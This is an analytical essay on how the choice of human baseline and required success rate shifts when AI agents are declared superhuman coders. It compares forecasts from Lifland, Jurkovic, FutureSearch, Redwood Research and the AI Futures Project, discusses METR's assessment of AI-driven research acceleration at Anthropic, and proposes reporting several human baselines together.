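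Opus 5.5 has a compute multiplier of 2.3, so comparing it with experts who needed 2.3 times less compute would erase its lead. At the recent pace, models would regain that lead in about three and a half months. Before December 2025, when the multiplier took 14 months to double, regaining it would have taken nearly 17 months.

The better experts' advantage would also look different on each measure. Opus 5.5's final score is 14% above the best experts', so experts who did 14% better would match it. At a doubling time of 14.6 months, a 14% improvement takes a little under three months. The model is therefore about three months ahead of the experts on either measure. A tester who combined the factor of 2.3 from the compute multiplier with the 14.6-month doubling time from the final scores would get a delay of almost 18 months, which is meaningless because it mixes the two measures.

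Jaffe and Sherburn warn that changing the baseliners can also alter the doubling time. Suppose a stronger expert makes the same progress as the previous one for the first few hours but gets much further by the end. Weak models, which finish with low scores, are compared with the expert's early progress, so their multipliers stay the same. Strong models' multipliers fall, so the trend from weak to strong models looks slower. Forecasts that use the trend would change too. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, although they call this a naive extrapolation.

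The required success rate can matter as much as the choice of people. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, METR's horizons are about five times shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%, so requiring 80% delays a claim by as much as a factor of 5 in the baseline does. Requiring both would delay it by 14 to 32 months in total, depending on the horizon's doubling time.

### How forecasters allowed for elite engineers

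Lifland and Jurkovic had to turn "the company's best engineer" into a number they could extrapolate. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months of working time if the times came from the best humans doing real tasks with strong incentives. His estimate was 10 years for METR's tasks and baseliners.

The second figure is 20 times the first, which means a delay of about 19 months at the forecast's doubling time of 4.5 months. Only part of that delay comes from the choice of people. Lifland also raised the figure because real work gives less clear feedback than METR's tasks, and he allowed for some of METR's graders being unrealistically strict. He was very unsure, with an 80% range of one month to 1,200 years for the higher figure.

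Jurkovic thought a horizon of a month and a half on METR's scale, about an eightieth of Lifland's figure, would be enough. With steady growth, that difference moves the date by 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it moves the date by less than eight months, because agents pass through the later doublings quickly. This may be part of the reason both forecasters' original time-horizon models had a median of 2027.

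The forecasters' other method started from RE-Bench. They set the bar at a score of 1.5, which they believed was roughly the best human's average. The median person scored 0.66 in eight hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached about 0.6 by making several attempts and keeping the best. Their fitted curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026, so they allowed most of a year or more for agents to get from the median person's level to the best person's. The delay formula doesn't apply here, because the curve flattens as scores approach a ceiling.

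FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders later. In the critique *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 – Not So Fast*, Schwarz explains where its forecasters disagreed with Lifland and Jurkovic:

| Remaining obstacle | Extra time FutureSearch expected |
|---|---|
| Large, complex codebases | 8 months |
| Working without clear feedback | 14 months |
| Cost and speed | 7 months |
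| Unforeseen problems, such as communication between agents | 10 months |

None of these 39 months explicitly accounts for better baseliners. Schwarz notes that METR's tasks reflect "competent" humans rather than the best at a leading company, so the trend may overstate progress, but he accepts the starting forecast. The best engineer matters mainly in the cost and speed row, because a superhuman coder has to be 30 times as fast. FutureSearch expected the price of a given AI ability to fall about tenfold a year, so a 30-fold reduction would take 18 months. It would take about 10 months at the 50-fold annual fall that Lifland and Jurkovic started from.

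Redwood Research made a smaller adjustment, halving METR's figures to estimate agents' horizons on engineering tasks inside an AI company. This moves the date later by one doubling time, or three to seven months. The baseline is company engineers who have the right skills but no special knowledge of the task. Redwood describes the factor of two as a guess that could change.

By April 2026, when the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts for the automated coder, Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that cut brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the cut may explain roughly a third of the change.

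Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reduced their reliance on time horizons in August, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their preferred alternative extrapolates the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that this factor minus 1 was doubling every five months. For the factor to rise from his estimate of 2 to the 20 he expects at the milestone, that difference must grow from 1 to 19. This takes 21 months and gives a date of about May 2028. Using the full model's factor of 32 instead would add less than four months.

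The project's latest update forecasts a harder milestone even earlier. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. An AI that could replace those researchers would presumably have to do their coding too.

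| Forecast | Milestone | Human comparison | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Company's best engineer | 2028 |
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Company's best engineer | 2030 |
| FutureSearch, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Company's best engineer | 2033 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Company's whole coding staff | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Company's whole coding staff | Mid-2030 |
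| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | World's best researchers | 2027 |

In April 2025, people using the same definition gave dates spread over five years, which is longer than any delay in the first table. The November forecast also has the strongest human comparison and the earliest date. The forecasters changed their minds mainly because of new evidence about how fast AI is improving. The blogger thezvi is less convinced, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

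### Declaring too early or too late

A low baseline can produce a superhuman claim that few people would accept. Lifland and Jurkovic report that METR's own baseliners had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, because so many of their attempts failed. Jurkovic therefore thought it possible that an AI with a 90-minute horizon would outperform people at many coding tasks. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, exceeded that baseline with a horizon of about 110 minutes.

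The baseline was weak, so critics could easily have dismissed a declaration that relied on it to call o3 superhuman. If the declaration had triggered limits on AI research, they would have delayed useful work for little benefit. Officials might also have paid less attention to the next declaration, even if a better test supported it.

A high bar risks letting AI change the pace of research before anyone claims it is superhuman. This appears to have happened at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). Human researchers remain in control and mostly use AI as an assistant. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about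 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it considers that share very uncertain.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. A test that required AI to replace the best engineers would therefore have missed Anthropic's acceleration of AI development.

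Infobae notes that the benchmark index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's staff estimated that its newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this estimate as very weak evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

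A company can also be slow to recognise that it has crossed its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. These thresholds concern research risks and don't depend on beating particular engineers, but a superhuman coder claim could similarly come late.

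A late declaration would matter most if progress sped up sharply. Redwood Research calculates that in the *AI 2027* scenario, superhuman coders arrive only six months before AI that could do most remote white-collar work. A tester whose bar took seven months longer to reach might announce a superhuman coder after AI could already do most of that work. Faster progress would shorten the delay in months, but if the higher bar required a horizon 18 times as long as the lower one, agents would still have to improve by that factor before the announcement.

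Declaring too late seems worse than declaring too early if the claim only triggers reporting or an outside review. Those steps are a small burden, and another test a few months later can correct a false alarm, but nobody can recover the months lost by starting them late. A false alarm would do more harm if the claim would stop a company's research, and the company would then have good reason to challenge the baseline.

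### Reporting several bars together

A tester can avoid relying on one baseline and its errors by using several in the same report. The report could give the agent's results against ordinary professionals, specialists new to the code, elite engineers who have had time to learn it, and the company's best engineer. Each result would need its own date, success rate and description of the people in the baseline.

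The tester could then use the date when agents pass a lower bar to predict when they will pass a higher one. Suppose an agent overtakes a group of specialists in January 2027, and a group of elite engineers is 4.4 times as fast as the specialists. According to the formula, agents will overtake the elite group between July 2027 and March 2028. If they still haven't by the summer of 2028, either progress has slowed or the elite engineers can do things that a difference in speed doesn't capture. The tester could look at the tasks on which agents still lose to help determine which.

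Using several bars would also make it harder for a developer to pick a favourable comparison afterwards, as long as the tester commits in advance to publishing the result for each one. Governments could attach inexpensive measures, such as outside review, to a lower bar and save more disruptive ones for a higher bar. A dispute over whether the company had chosen its best engineer would then delay only the measures tied to the comparison with that engineer.

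Extra human baselines cost money, though less if elite engineers attempt only the tasks on which the agent has beaten cheaper engineers. A bigger problem is that headlines may mention just one result. "AI beats programmers" could refer to any of the groups, so the tester should name the human group in the claim itself.

The AI Futures Project already forecasts separate dates for the automated coder, for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work, and for superintelligence. It also tracks how much AI speeds up engineers. A tester could report a similar measure alongside the human baselines, because Anthropic's research sped up while people were still doing the parts that AI couldn't do alone.
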